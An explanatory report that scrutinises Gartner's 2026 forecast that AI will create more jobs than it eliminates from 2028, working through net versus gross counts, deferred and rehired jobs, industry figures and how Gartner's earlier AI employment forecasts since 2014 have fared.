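# Gartner's forecast that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates from 2028

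## What did Gartner forecast in May 2026?

On 19 May 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will create more jobs than it eliminates, beginning in 2028. Because the forecast is about the net number of jobs, AI could still eliminate many jobs both before and after 2028. Gartner addressed the forecast to chief human resources officers (CHROs), the executives in charge of hiring, training and promotion, and advised them on how to prepare their staff.

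Six days earlier, Gartner (2026) had predicted that by 2027 half of the enterprises without a comprehensive AI people strategy would lose their top AI talent to competitors. Such a strategy is a plan for training, supporting, informing and deploying staff as the firm adopts AI. The prediction is about skilled people moving between firms, so it could be right or wrong whatever happens to the number of jobs.

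### Gartner's business

Gartner, based in Stamford, Connecticut, sells research and advice to executives. It took in $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About 78 per cent of that, $5.1 billion, came from its subscription business, called Insights. Client firms pay upfront, usually under multi-year contracts, for their executives to read Gartner's research and question its analysts. Conferences brought in another $645 million and consulting $552 million.

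Gartner advised more than 13,000 enterprises in 2025, and a year earlier it said its clients were in nearly 90 countries and territories. Heads of IT and their teams account for more than three quarters of its contract value. The 19 May release was for HR, one of the smaller parts of Gartner's market, which shares the rest of the contract value with finance, marketing, legal, sales and supply chain.

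Gartner's forecasts can easily reach executives. Gartner counted more than 500,000 direct interactions with clients in 2025, and over 83,000 executives attended its 53 large conferences. Trade journals for HR managers also report the headlines. Gartner displays the 2028 claim, without numbers, on its web page for business leaders. Its article *Forget Layoffs*, which plays down AI as a cause of job cuts, repeats the claim beside a sign-up form for prospective clients.

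Gartner has a stake in the subject because it advises companies on choosing AI tools and advises the vendors of those tools on what to build and how to price it. In their letter to shareholders, chief executive Gene Hall and chief financial officer Craig Safian called AI a "long-term growth runway", saying that executives will be dealing with the changes for many years. Client demand also shapes Gartner's research. Software analyses what clients search for and ask about, and analysts write about the topics it identifies as most urgent.

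Because Gartner sells advice, it benefits from describing change as large enough that clients need help and manageable enough that the help will work. The release of 19 May closely fits that description. This doesn't show that Gartner slanted the forecast towards optimism, since a prediction of mass unemployment might sell just as much advice as a prediction of growth, and the release is also alarming about careers.

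### The release of 19 May

Gartner (2026) opened the release with the forecast and drew a conclusion from it in the same sentence: employers will "therefore" need strong internal talent pipelines to meet their demand for staff. A talent pipeline is the supply of employees whom an organisation is preparing for posts that it will later need to fill. (The release carries the date 19 May, but its web address contains 13 May, the date of the talent prediction, so the two are easy to confuse.)

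Kaelyn Lowmaster, a director analyst in Gartner's HR practice, expects the gains from AI to exceed the losses eventually, but warned that it will "break down millions of careers" on the way, a line the trade press repeated. Gartner's explanation is that AI automates many entry-level roles and leaves junior employees fewer chances to build judgment, so employers may later find nobody ready for the jobs AI helps create. The release gives no estimate to support "millions".

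Gartner advises CHROs to promote people for their skills rather than mainly for their experience. It recommends identifying the skills that matter most at the next level, dropping obsolete ones, and speeding up the learning of the rest with simulations, guided practice and rewards for people who build new capabilities. Lowmaster argues that employees with AI support can meet their current targets without the depth of expertise that harder jobs demand, so good performance in one job no longer shows that someone is ready for the next. Gartner also tells CHROs to look for "skills promise", meaning employees who learn quickly, adapt well and have the foundations for a senior role, even if their record doesn't match what the organisation used to require.

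The case for the advice comes from the argument about careers, and the forecast mostly adds urgency, even though the word "therefore" presents the advice as following from the forecast. If the forecast comes true for the world as a whole, the new jobs may still appear in firms, countries or occupations other than the ones a given CHRO hires for, and a shrinking employer has little use for many people ready for promotion. The advice could also be sound if the forecast failed. If AI does take away the work in which juniors learn, employers may run short of experienced people even while the economy around them is losing jobs.

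### The evidence for the date

For a forecast about numbers of jobs, the release has remarkably few numbers in it. Gartner gave no total for jobs created or jobs eliminated, no range of uncertainty, no breakdown by country or industry, and no account of how it decides that AI created a job. (An update in November 2026 did have totals: 10.6 million jobs created and 8.9 million eliminated by 2030, according to IANS's *AI to create more jobs than it kills by 2030* (2026), a news agency report.)

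The only statistics in the release come from a survey of 110 HR leaders that Gartner carried out in December 2025. It found that 40 per cent of organisations had eliminated outdated roles and that nearly half had redesigned their teams to be more cross-functional or agile. These percentages cannot serve as evidence for the forecast, which appears a few lines above them, because they describe what organisations had already done, not what will happen from 2028. Eliminating an outdated role need not put anyone out of work, since the person may move to another post. Gartner said the changes were meant to better fit "evolving business needs", which can include much besides AI. None of the published results covers jobs that AI created, although the forecast depends on both jobs created and jobs eliminated.

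The sample is also small. Forty per cent of 110 is 44 people, and even a random sample of 110 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

The 2028 date is older than the survey. Poitevin, Lovelock and colleagues (2025), in *AI Won’t Cause a Jobs Apocalypse, but It Will Unleash Job Chaos*, a Gartner forecast of 3 November 2025, already expected more job gains than losses "starting in 2028-2029". The headline of the May release credits "HR Research" with revealing the forecast, but the HR practice probably took the date from colleagues elsewhere in the firm, who had worked it out half a year earlier, and based its advice on it.

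The forecast's two-year window, 2028 to 2029, became a single year, 2028. The wider window was still in use in May 2026, when HR Leader, an Australian trade journal, reported Gartner's separate prediction that "autonomous business" will create more jobs than it eliminates by 2028 to 2029. Autonomous business is Gartner's term for a firm in which AI agents and other automated systems make decisions and act with some independence. The one-year difference matters little in a forecast of this kind, but "2028" looks more precise than the underlying work supports.

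Gartner's work on the forecast is behind a paywall. For more detail, Gartner refers clients to a report titled *AI Is Breaking Careers: Reset Your Approach to Internal Talent Advancement*, which, from its title, is probably more about promotion than job totals. The public can read only a short abstract of the November 2025 forecast. Outsiders can compare the 2028 claim with other evidence about jobs, but they cannot work out from the release how Gartner arrived at it.

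### Gross, net and crossover

An invented example shows what Gartner is and isn't predicting. Suppose a town has 10,000 jobs, and someone can record exactly how many jobs AI adds and removes there each year.

| Year | Jobs created | Jobs eliminated | Net for the year | Running total since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 50 | −30 | −30 |
| 2027 | 35 | 55 | −20 | −50 |
| 2028 | 50 | 45 | +5 | −45 |
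| 2029 | 60 | 45 | +15 | −30 |
| 2030 | 65 | 45 | +20 | −10 |
| 2031 | 70 | 45 | +25 | +15 |

Jobs created and jobs eliminated are gross figures, meaning each counts changes in one direction only. Net job creation is jobs created minus jobs eliminated over the same period. In this town it turns positive in 2028, the crossover year, which is the first year in which AI creates more jobs than it eliminates. AI still eliminates 45 jobs there that year.

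The last column gives the running total of the yearly results. At the end of 2028 the town is still down 45 jobs, because that year's small gain offsets little of the losses from the previous two years. It takes until 2031 for the gains to make up for all the losses since 2026. The total stops falling at the crossover, but recovering the lost jobs can take years more. Even when the total recovers, the clerk who lost a job in 2026 may not be the person who gets one in 2031.

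Running totals also depend on the year the count starts. The town loses a net 10 jobs from 2026 to 2030, but it gains a net 40 if the count starts in 2028.

Gartner's phrase "beginning in 2028" most naturally refers to the yearly net figure, so 2028 would be the first year in which AI creates more jobs than it eliminates. This leaves open when, or whether, the gains will make up for the jobs AI eliminated earlier. Transformed jobs, which continue to exist but with substantially different tasks, skills or responsibilities, count as neither created nor eliminated.

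The trade press blurred these distinctions almost immediately. HRD's *Employers told to prepare internal teams for emerging AI roles* said that AI will "start creating new roles in 2028", which mistakes a net figure for a gross one. In the invented town, AI was creating jobs from the first year. HR Grapevine's *Employers urged to redesign internal talent pipelines to ensure AI job gains* (2026) reprinted much of the release but changed "beginning in 2028" to "by 2028". That could mean an earlier crossover or a running total that is already positive in 2028, which would be a far stronger claim than Gartner's. HR Dive softened the forecast, writing that AI "may begin" to create more jobs than it eliminates as soon as 2028, whereas Gartner wrote "will" and gave no probability.

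### Attribution and the counterfactual

Real economies have no perfect record-keeper like the invented town's. Employment statistics generally show how many people work, but seldom why a job appeared or vanished, which makes it hard to tell whether AI or something else caused a given gain or loss. If a call centre installs a chatbot, loses its largest customer and cuts 30 jobs in the same month, there is no obvious way to divide the 30 between the two causes. The employer's own account may not help. In *Forget Layoffs*, Gartner argued that technology executives like to attribute layoffs to AI because the stock market rewards them for it, and judged 79 per cent of "AI layoffs" to be unrelated to AI. Jobs created are also hard to attribute, since a firm that advertises for an "AI engineer" might have hired a software engineer anyway. Every such judgment depends on a counterfactual, meaning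 what employment would have been without AI. If the town grows from 10,000 jobs to 10,100 but would have reached 10,150 without AI, then the town has 50 fewer jobs because of AI, even though employment rose. Nobody can observe the 10,150, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance by comparing occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not.

The choice of that baseline matters for what Gartner calls deferred jobs, positions that some executives postpone creating because of AI. "Deferred jobs are not the same as lost jobs," John Lovelock, Gartner's chief of research, said in remarks that IANS quoted in November 2026. That is true for existing staff, who keep their jobs. But compared with what would have happened without AI, each deferred position means one job fewer for as long as the delay lasts. In the invented town, AI adds a net five jobs in 2028. If AI also leads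 employers there to put off ten posts they would otherwise have filled that year, the town has five fewer jobs than it would have had without AI, but Gartner's method would still count 2028 as the crossover.

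## What figures lie behind the forecast?

Outsiders have to piece Gartner's jobs model together from a public abstract, a few press releases and its analysts' comments to reporters, all from the twelve months starting in November 2025. These sources give much the same general picture, in which AI eliminates few jobs, creates slightly more and changes a great many, but some of their numbers are hard to reconcile.

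### From November 2025 to May 2026

Besides the crossover date, the abstract that Poitevin and colleagues published on 3 November 2025 includes a figure of 32 million jobs transformed each year, "requiring upskilling or refactoring". Refactoring is a programming term for reorganising code without changing what it does, and here it presumably means redesigning the job. The abstract has no figures for jobs created or eliminated.

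Eight days later Helen Poitevin, the lead analyst, presented the findings at a Gartner conference in Barcelona. In the accompanying release, Gartner (2025) described four scenarios, which differ in whether people want AI to do the work or help them do it, and whether the work itself changes. Two of the scenarios leave fewer workers. In one, customer service staff handle only what AI can't; in the other, an "AI-first" enterprise runs with few people or none. The other two scenarios keep many workers, who either use AI to do more of their present work or take on harder problems, such as personalised medicine. Poitevin expects all four to happen. The number of jobs AI creates and eliminates would depend largely on how common each scenario is, but Gartner did not publish those shares.

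According to *AI-led job cuts don't always mean stronger ROI*, a Computerworld article of 5 May 2026, Gartner estimated that AI agents and similar tools will automate about 6 million of the world's roughly 2 billion jobs between 2023 and 2029. That is 0.3 per cent of jobs over seven years, or about 860,000 a year. Gartner also expected AI projects to generate new demand for labour in 2027 and 2028, which would offset AI-related cuts the following year.

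The article, published two weeks before Gartner's HR practice announced 2028, put the crossover at 2029. *By 2027, AI will create more jobs than it destroys* (2025), a report by the news agency IANS from a Gartner conference in Kochi, India, gives 2027. The conference took place two weeks after the November analysis came out. IANS may have misreported the date. If it did not, Gartner's dates for the crossover ranged from 2027 to 2029 within about six months.

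### The update of November 2026

Gartner published new totals on 10 November 2026, again at its Barcelona conference. Gibson (2026), in *AI set to drive a net increase in jobs by 2030*, reproduced most of the release. The main figures, in millions of jobs, are these:

| | 2026 alone | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs created | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Jobs eliminated | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Net job creation | −0.6 | +1.7 |
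| Deferred jobs | 1.3 | 5 |

By Gartner's estimate, AI eliminated 600,000 more jobs than it created in 2026. That is consistent with a crossover in 2028, but the forecast depends on a global turnaround that had not yet begun. Gartner also expects that by 2030, 435.5 million workers will have to adapt to changes in their tasks, their methods and the limits of their responsibilities.

Those 435.5 million people are "just over 20%" of workers, so Gartner must be using a workforce of a little under 2.2 billion, but roughly 3.5 billion people worldwide are in work. Открытые системы's *К 2030 году число созданных благодаря ИИ рабочих мест превысит число потерянных* (2026), a Russian trade-press article with details that the English coverage lacks, reports that the totals leave out China and India. That would probably explain the gap, and it would mean that Gartner's "worldwide" figures exclude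 the two most populous countries. Both employ huge numbers of people in manufacturing, and India also has a large industry in outsourced IT and office work, so including them could move the result in either direction.

A net gain of 1.7 million jobs is about 0.08 per cent of a workforce of that size, or one extra job for every 1,300 existing ones. As recently as October 2025, Gartner (2025) was forecasting more than 500 million net new jobs by 2036, nearly 300 times as many. The 1.7 million gain is also small compared with the number of jobs Gartner expects AI to create and the number it expects AI to eliminate. If AI eliminated 20 per cent more jobs than expected, or created 17 per cent fewer, the result would be a net loss. Employment forecasters often miss by more than that, especially when they have to separate the effect of one technology from everything else in the economy.

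### The industry figures

Gartner published separate figures for three groups of industries. The largest is what it calls asset-intensive industries, which make physical products or depend on expensive infrastructure. Post Today (2026), a Thai news site, gives manufacturing, energy and transport as examples in its version of the release. In the table, the row for other industries is the world total minus the three groups, and the workforce column is the number of jobs eliminated divided by their share of the workforce. Because Gartner rounds its percentages, the workforce sizes are approximate.

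| Industry group | Created by 2030 (millions) | Eliminated by 2030 (millions) | Net (millions) | Eliminated jobs as share of workforce | Implied workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-intensive | 6.4 | 6.0 | +0.4 | 0.4% | about 1.5 billion |
| Public sector | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4% | about 225 million |
| Technology | 1.9 | 0.4 | +1.5 | 1.8% | about 22 million |
| Other industries | 1.9 | 1.6 | +0.3 | not published | not published |
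| World total | 10.6 | 8.9 | +1.7 | 0.4% (calculated) | just under 2.2 billion |

On these figures, the technology industry employs about one worker in a hundred but supplies 1.5 million of the 1.7 million net new jobs forecast worldwide. *Gartner says AI will create more jobs than it destroys* (Martins, 2026) gives the industry's share as 89 per cent. In the rest of the economy, AI is forecast to create 8.7 million jobs and eliminate 8.5 million. An error of 3 per cent in either number would be enough to turn that gain into a net loss.

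Poitevin told Martins that software and services already create more jobs than they eliminate, and that the gap will widen, with "up to 2 million jobs gained and about 402,000 jobs lost". "Up to" suggests a ceiling, but the release gives 1.9 million as the expected number. To reach that number, technology firms would have to add about 8.5 per cent to their workforce because of AI. If technology was already gaining jobs in 2026, the other industries together must have lost more than 600,000, which is Gartner's figure for the net loss across all industries that year.

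Nearly 70 per cent of technology workers have jobs with high exposure to AI, meaning that AI can do or speed up a large share of their tasks. Gartner nevertheless expects AI to eliminate only 1.8 per cent of the industry's jobs. Gartner evidently doesn't treat high exposure as a sign that a job will disappear.

The public sector is the only one of the three groups with a net loss (Tilo, 2026, *AI to create more jobs than it eliminates by 2030*). According to Открытые системы, Gartner reasons that governments have no growing revenue to pursue, so they will use AI to become more efficient and cut staff. Gartner also expects governments to spend too little on AI to relieve severe skills shortages, which have other causes. The two expectations are compatible, since a ministry can cut clerks and still fail to find engineers.

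Gartner has become more optimistic about jobs in financial services. In late 2025 Poitevin expected insurance and banking, along with government and education, to lose more jobs than they gained, according to ITPro's *Gartner says AI won't create a 'jobs apocalypse'*. A year later Gartner expected gains in finance to be about as large as losses, or slightly larger, because it now considers higher productivity there very likely, Открытые системы reported. The change may well be sensible, but if one year of new evidence can reverse the forecast for banking, it could also reverse the forecast for the world outside technology, where gains and losses are almost equal.

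### The range from 0.4 to 1.8 per cent

Gartner projects that "between 0.4% and 1.8% of workers" will lose a job because of AI by 2030. Asset-intensive industries and the public sector both have a rate of 0.4%, and technology has a rate of 1.8%, so the range almost certainly runs from the least affected industries to the most affected one rather than showing a margin of error.

The world total supports this. Eliminating 8.9 million jobs in a workforce of just under 2.2 billion gives a rate of 0.4 per cent, the bottom of the range. Forecasters don't normally put their central estimate at the edge of their margin of error. If 1.8 per cent of all workers lost their jobs, the number would be close to 40 million, more than four times Gartner's total.

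The distinction is easy to miss, partly because the release has a subheading about job losses affecting up to 1.8 per cent of workers globally. Открытые системы took 1.8 per cent to be the share of all employees who will lose work, and gave the total of 8.9 million in the same paragraph.

### Should deferred jobs count as losses?

Gartner counts deferred jobs separately from eliminated ones. It expects that by 2030 executives will have delayed hiring 5 million people by postponing new positions. If all 5 million counted as losses, the net gain of 1.7 million jobs would become a net loss of 3.3 million. For 2026 alone, the loss would grow from 0.6 million to 1.9 million.

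Whether deferred jobs should count depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose an insurer planned to open a claims office with 20 staff in January 2026 but decided to wait for the results of an AI trial. If the office opens a year late, 20 people go without those jobs for a year, but the delay makes no difference to employment by 2030. If it never opens, there are 20 fewer jobs in 2030, the same as if the insurer had opened the office and then closed it. In 2026, nobody can tell which will happen, and Gartner would record 20 deferred jobs either way.

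The world total depends on how many of the deferred posts employers eventually create. Открытые системы reported that deferrals fell from 2.1 million in 2025 (the article has "2005", evidently a misprint) to 1.3 million in 2026, and that Gartner expects 0.4 million in 2030. If every delay is short, and only the posts deferred in 2030 are still missing at the end of that year, AI's net effect is a gain of about 1.3 million jobs. If employers never create any of the deferred posts, it is a loss of 3.3 million. AI would have reduced employment overall if more than about 34 per cent of the 5 million deferred posts were still missing in 2030.

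Gartner's wording leaves it unclear how permanent the deferrals are. Lovelock said that deferred jobs "simply aren't created", which sounds final, but the Thai version of his remark in Post Today describes them as jobs that employers have not created yet. The Thai wording fits better with the rest of the release, which refers to delay and postponement.

A fair number of the hiring deferrals may well become permanent. According to Открытые системы, employers are holding off until they see what their AI projects achieve. Where a project succeeds, the employer may find that it can manage without the extra staff, so deferrals would tend to become permanent where AI works best. The article also describes companies leaving existing vacancies open. When someone resigns and the employer doesn't replace them, the payroll shrinks even though nobody has lost a job. However, the article suggests that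 companies use AI as grounds for putting off expansion. Some of them would probably have put it off anyway because of weak sales or high interest rates, and those posts should not count as jobs lost to AI.

The number to subtract therefore lies somewhere between zero and the full 5 million. A better method would count the posts still missing because of AI in each year, and also account for them when employers finally fill them. If Gartner treats a post that opens in 2028 after a two-year delay as a job that AI created, it would be counting the recovery but not the earlier loss, and 2028 would look better than it was. Gartner has not said publicly how it handles such cases.

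Rehired workers raise a similar problem. On 28 October 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers will rehire 30 per cent of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they overhaul their workforce planning. For large companies the share is probably about 40 per cent, according to Открытые системы. Thirty per cent of the 8.9 million eliminated jobs is 2.7 million, which is more than the net gain, although the number of rehires would be lower if some of those jobs were already vacant. If Gartner includes the rehires in its 10.6 million jobs created, the net figure is still correct because each rehire cancels out one cut, but up to a quarter of the "new" jobs would be old ones. If it counts the original cuts but not the rehires, the true net gain could be as high as 4.4 million.

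### When do the totals start?

"By 2030" doesn't specify when the period begins. The May estimate of 6 million automated roles counted from 2023, but the November totals may start from a different year, and the starting year affects what Gartner is predicting for the next few years.

If the count starts in 2026, when AI eliminated 2.2 million jobs, that leaves 6.7 million losses for the four years from 2027 to 2030, or about 1.7 million a year. Job creation would average 2.25 million a year, up from 1.6 million. The crossover would then come from both a 40 per cent rise in job creation and a fall of about a quarter in job elimination. An earlier start would leave even fewer losses for the years ahead. Losses would stay level, at 2.2 million a year, only if the count starts in 2027.

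The figures for deferred jobs make it unlikely that the 5 million total starts in 2027. Gartner expects deferrals to decline from 1.3 million in 2026 to 0.4 million in 2030, but a total starting in 2027 would require an average of more than 1.5 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The total could start in 2025 if deferrals drop to about 0.4 million in 2027 and stay there, or in 2026 if they decline more slowly. If Gartner uses the same period for all its totals, it must expect AI to eliminate fewer jobs per year in the late 2020s than in 2026.

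The predicted decline is surprising because AI is improving quickly and spreading to more firms. It also differs from the 2025 model as described by Aigazine, a website of uncertain reliability, which said that both losses and gains would rise steadily through 2030. Gartner has not publicly explained the decline, but its prediction about rehiring suggests it may believe that employers cut too many jobs too early and will become more careful.

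The update is consistent with a crossover in 2028, but also with one in other years. The table shows three invented paths for net job creation, in millions. Each starts with Gartner's figure for 2026 and ends with its total for 2030.

| Crossover year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| 2028 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
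| 2029 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +1.7 |

If the totals do start in 2026 or earlier, the update is in one respect bolder than the May forecast, because a positive total by 2030 means the gains will have made up for the earlier losses.

### The figures for transformed jobs

Gartner expects AI to change far more jobs than it creates or eliminates, but its daily and annual figures for those changes are hard to reconcile. In a November 2025 release, Poitevin said that every day 150,000 jobs will "evolve through upskilling" and another 70,000 will need redesigning, and Gartner put the annual total at "over 32 million". But 220,000 jobs a day makes 80 million a year, or 55 million counting only the 250 or so working days. The 150,000 alone would come to 55 million over a full calendar year. Reaching 32 million requires leaving out the 70,000 and assuming about 213 working days, roughly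 what a European employee works in a year after holidays. Gartner may have done something like this, but its abstract describes the 32 million as jobs that need upskilling or refactoring, which ought to include both groups.

The figures may disagree partly because they refer to different things. ITPro reported the daily numbers as people who need training "over the next few years", whereas Gartner's release referred to jobs and dated the 32 million a year from 2028–2029. A person can need training without their job changing much, and the same job can change more than once.

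The 435.5 million workers in the November 2026 update fit the daily figures much better than the annual one. At 220,000 a day, reaching 435.5 million would take about five and a half years, roughly the time from mid-2025 to the end of 2030. At 32 million a year, it would take more than 13 years. Poitevin was still using the 32 million figure in May 2026, according to *AI-led job cuts don’t always mean stronger ROI*. Either Gartner raised its estimate steeply within six months, or "having to adapt" covers much milder changes than "transformed" does. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that the 435.5 million include many people whose jobs will change only slightly.

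### What Gartner has not published

Besides the starting year, Gartner has not published its method, its counterfactual or any margin of error. The method matters most for attribution, because Gartner's own evidence on how AI affects staffing is mixed. *Forget Layoffs* reported that productivity gains from AI explain less than 1 per cent of the layoffs that employers announced in the first half of 2025. It also cited a study in which about a third of the teams using AI reported high productivity gains, none of which led to a net reduction in headcount. Yet *AI-led job cuts don’t always mean stronger ROI* described a Gartner survey of 350 business leaders at large organisations that already use AI agents and similar tools, in which 80 per cent said AI had reduced headcount, in some cases by up to 20 per cent. Differences in date and sample explain some of the contrast. Even so, a forecast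 based on the layoff data would show far fewer eliminated jobs than one based on the survey, and the public can't tell how Gartner arrived at 2.2 million for 2026.

The counterfactual matters just as much for jobs created. Technology employment was growing long before today's AI tools existed, so Gartner needs to estimate how much it would have grown without them. If that estimate is too low, Gartner will count ordinary growth as jobs created by AI in the industry that supplies most of the net gain.

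Gartner has not published a margin of error, so the best available guide to the uncertainty is how much its numbers have changed. In May 2026 it expected AI to automate about 6 million roles by 2029. Six months later it expected AI to eliminate 8.9 million jobs by 2030. The later figure covers an extra year and may use a different starting point or definition, so the 2.9 million difference does not come entirely from Gartner revising its forecast. The difference is still considerably larger than the forecast net gain of 1.7 million jobs.

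## How have Gartner's earlier forecasts about AI and jobs fared?

Gartner has forecast AI's effect on employment since at least 2014. Its forecasts have gone from a third of all jobs lost, to half a billion gained, to a small net gain in its current model.

| Date of forecast | Claim | Target year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Software, robots and smart machines will take over one in three jobs | 2025 |
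| December 2017 | AI will create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate 1.8 million | 2020 |
| December 2017 | AI's net job creation will reach two million | 2025 |
| 2024 | AI will create more than half a billion net new jobs | 2033 |
| October 2024 | A fifth of organisations will use AI to cut over half of their middle-management posts | 2026 |
| April and October 2025 | AI will create more than half a billion net new jobs | 2036 |
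| October 2025 | AI's effect on the number of jobs worldwide will be neutral | Through 2026 |
| 3 November 2025 | AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | From 2028–2029 |
| 10 November 2025 | The same | By 2028 |
| 17 November 2025 | The same, according to press reports | By 2027 |
| May 2026 | The same | From 2028 |

### One in three jobs by 2025

Peter Sondergaard, then Gartner's head of research, made the 2014 forecast at the firm's conference in Orlando. *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025* (Barajas, 2014) reported his prediction that by 2025 a third of jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines". He argued that digital businesses need less labour and that machines make sense of data faster than people do. His forecast covered office workers as well as factory workers. Computerworld quoted him as saying "Knowledge work will be automated" and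 gave the example of software that had moved on from marking multiple-choice tests to marking essays.

If Sondergaard meant that there would be a third fewer jobs, he was wrong. US payrolls, for instance, grew from about 140 million in October 2014 to about 159 million in 2025. But he may have meant that machines would take a third of existing jobs while new ones appeared elsewhere. His colleague Andrea Di Maio seems to have read it that way, since Reason's *Robots To Steal One-In-Three Human Jobs by 2025* quotes him as saying, "Jobs will certainly be created, but how many will be destroyed?"

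If the forecast counted only jobs lost, and not jobs created, rising employment can't disprove it. But losing a third of all jobs over eleven years would mean losing about 65 million a year, based on the workforce of just under 2.2 billion that Gartner's current model appears to use. According to Gibson, Gartner estimates that AI eliminated 2.2 million jobs in 2026. The comparison is rough because robots and ordinary software replace workers too, but they would have to eliminate nearly thirty times as many jobs as AI does to make up the difference. The forecast failed on this reading as well. It comes closer to the truth if "converted" only means that software now does much of the work in a job that a person still holds, but that is hard to reconcile with the remark about needing less labour.

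Sondergaard was more accurate about the kind of work. *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?*, an informal scorecard of Gartner's yearly technology trends, gives three out of five to the "smart machines" that Gartner expected in 2014. Its entry *Smart Machines* explains that such machines did eventually arrive, but through the large language models behind today's chatbots, which Gartner had not foreseen.

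### The first crossover, in 2020

Three years after Sondergaard's speech, Gartner (2017) forecast that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated from 2020. It predicted a net gain of 500,000 jobs that year, "reaching two million net-new jobs in 2025". It's unclear whether the two million was a yearly figure or a running total. If it was yearly and rose steadily, AI would have added 7.5 million jobs from 2020 to 2025. If it was a running total, the yearly gain would have fallen to an average of 300,000 after 2020, which fits badly with a forecast of growing benefits.

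Svetlana Sicular, a research vice president, based the forecast on major past innovations, many of which she said had brought temporary job loss, then recovery, and then a transformation of business. She expected AI to eliminate millions of middle- and low-level positions and to create millions of others, some of them entry-level. In her view, most "calamitous warnings" confused AI with automation and overlooked augmentation, in which AI helps a worker do a task instead of taking it over.

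Nobody can check the 2020 figures directly, because nobody counted the jobs that AI created or eliminated that year. Total employment would not show a gain of half a million jobs either, because the pandemic caused a much larger fall. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated that it left 114 million fewer people in work in 2020 than in 2019. The best-known count of losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that tallies announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. HCAMag's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* reports that the firm had attributed 116,175 cuts to AI since January 2026, but the firm began listing AI as a reason only in 2023. Its count covers only one country, and there is no equivalent count of jobs created.

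Gartner's own later figures are therefore the best test of its 2017 forecast. By its estimate, AI eliminated 600,000 more jobs than it created in 2026, and the crossover to net job creation is still to come. For the 2017 forecast to be right too, AI would have had to become a net creator of jobs in 2020, add two million by 2025 and then start eliminating more jobs than it created within a year. This is possible, since the AI of 2026 can do far more office work than the AI of 2017. But in its releases of late 2025, Gartner presents the crossover as new and doesn't mention an earlier one. More likely the earlier crossover never happened, or was too small to notice. Gartner predicted a crossover a little over two years ahead both in 2017 and in late 2025.

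### Criticism of the change between 2014 and 2017

The harshest critic was HfS, a rival analyst firm. Horses for Sources' *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip* (2018), a post on the HfS blog, accused Gartner of switching from predicting that AI would destroy jobs to predicting that it would create them, without evidence for either claim. HfS looked for an example of a new job in the 2017 release and found none. Gartner had said that retailers would save money by eliminating repetitive jobs and would need to spend some of the savings on training sales staff. HfS replied that if only some of the money goes back into staff, retailers will employ fewer people. It also asked why anyone should expect companies that earn higher profits through automation to hire.

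The point about retailers is fair, but it doesn't settle what happens in the whole economy, where customers or shareholders may spend the savings on something else. HfS was also right that Gartner had reversed itself. Treating the first forecast as gross and the second as net doesn't reconcile them, because Gartner's forecast of gross losses had also shrunk, from a third of all jobs by 2025 to 1.8 million in 2020. There is nothing wrong with changing a forecast, but in its 2017 release Gartner blamed unnamed others for the calamitous warnings when it had issued one of the most quoted itself. Digital Journal's *Automation is not eating jobs, states Gartner* reports that Sondergaard, who was still head of research, told a Gartner conference that the secret to digital business is people. It also notes that Gartner did not explain how it had arrived at the net gain of 500,000.

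HfS had a commercial interest in the quarrel, and its post also promotes its own survey. Some of its mockery was misplaced, too. It called Gartner's prediction that "robo-bosses" would supervise more than three million workers by 2018 a "whopper", but the prediction was not absurd. By the end of that year Uber alone had more than three million drivers, and its software assigned their trips and set their fares, though whether that makes the software a boss depends on how one defines a boss.

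### Half a billion new jobs

By 2024 Gartner had become far more optimistic. The journalist Lucas Mearian reported its forecast that AI would create more than half a billion net new jobs by 2033. Pieter den Hamer, a Gartner analyst, made the forecast conditional on other economic conditions staying more or less stable. He expected employers to cut staff over time in jobs that consist largely of producing content, unless demand grew or the jobs changed. He also said that generative AI was not yet a significant threat to jobs because only 15 per cent of organisations had effectively adopted it.

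A year later, *Adapting Workforce Strategies to Prepare for AI's Impact on Jobs* (Poitevin, den Hamer and McRae, 2025) forecast "over half a billion net-new human jobs" by 2036, the same number as before but with the deadline pushed back three years. Gartner repeated this forecast at its Orlando conference that October.

The forecast's deadline is ten years away, so nobody can call it false yet, but it is very hard to reconcile with the net gain of 1.7 million jobs that Gartner now expects by 2030. To get from that gain to the forecast total, AI would have to add about 83 million net new jobs every year from 2031 to 2036. World employment has lately grown by roughly 50 million a year from all causes.

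Differences in definition don't explain most of the gap. Открытые системы reported that the 1.7 million figure excludes China and India. The half billion may include them, but scaling the net gain up to all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers gives only 2.7 million. "Net new" can also be business jargon for "entirely new", in which case the half billion would be a gross figure, comparable to the 10.6 million jobs created by 2030 in the current model. AI would still have to create more than 80 million jobs a year after that to reach half a billion. The only current figure of a similar size is the 435.5 million workers who will have to adapt to changes in their jobs. Perhaps the older forecast counted many transformed jobs as new ones, but Gartner has not said so.

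Gartner most likely dropped the old forecast. Helen Poitevin was the lead author of both the April 2025 report and the November analysis that put the crossover at 2028–2029. Gartner's conference releases also suggest this. On 20 October 2025, in Orlando, Gartner (2025) said that AI's impact on global jobs would be "neutral through 2026" and then gave the half-billion forecast for 2036. Three weeks later, in Barcelona, Gartner (2025) issued much the same text, including the sentence about neutrality, but replaced the half-billion forecast with a prediction that AI would create more jobs than it destroys by 2028.

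### "Neutral through 2026"

Whether AI's effect was neutral depends on how small a change must be to count as neutral. Gartner estimates a net loss for 2026 of about 0.03 per cent of the workforce in its model. Adding the 1.3 million deferred jobs brings the shortfall to about 0.09 per cent. Most people would call either figure neutral, so by Gartner's own estimates the forecast has held up. By the same standard, however, the net gain of 0.08 per cent that Gartner forecasts for 2030 is also neutral.

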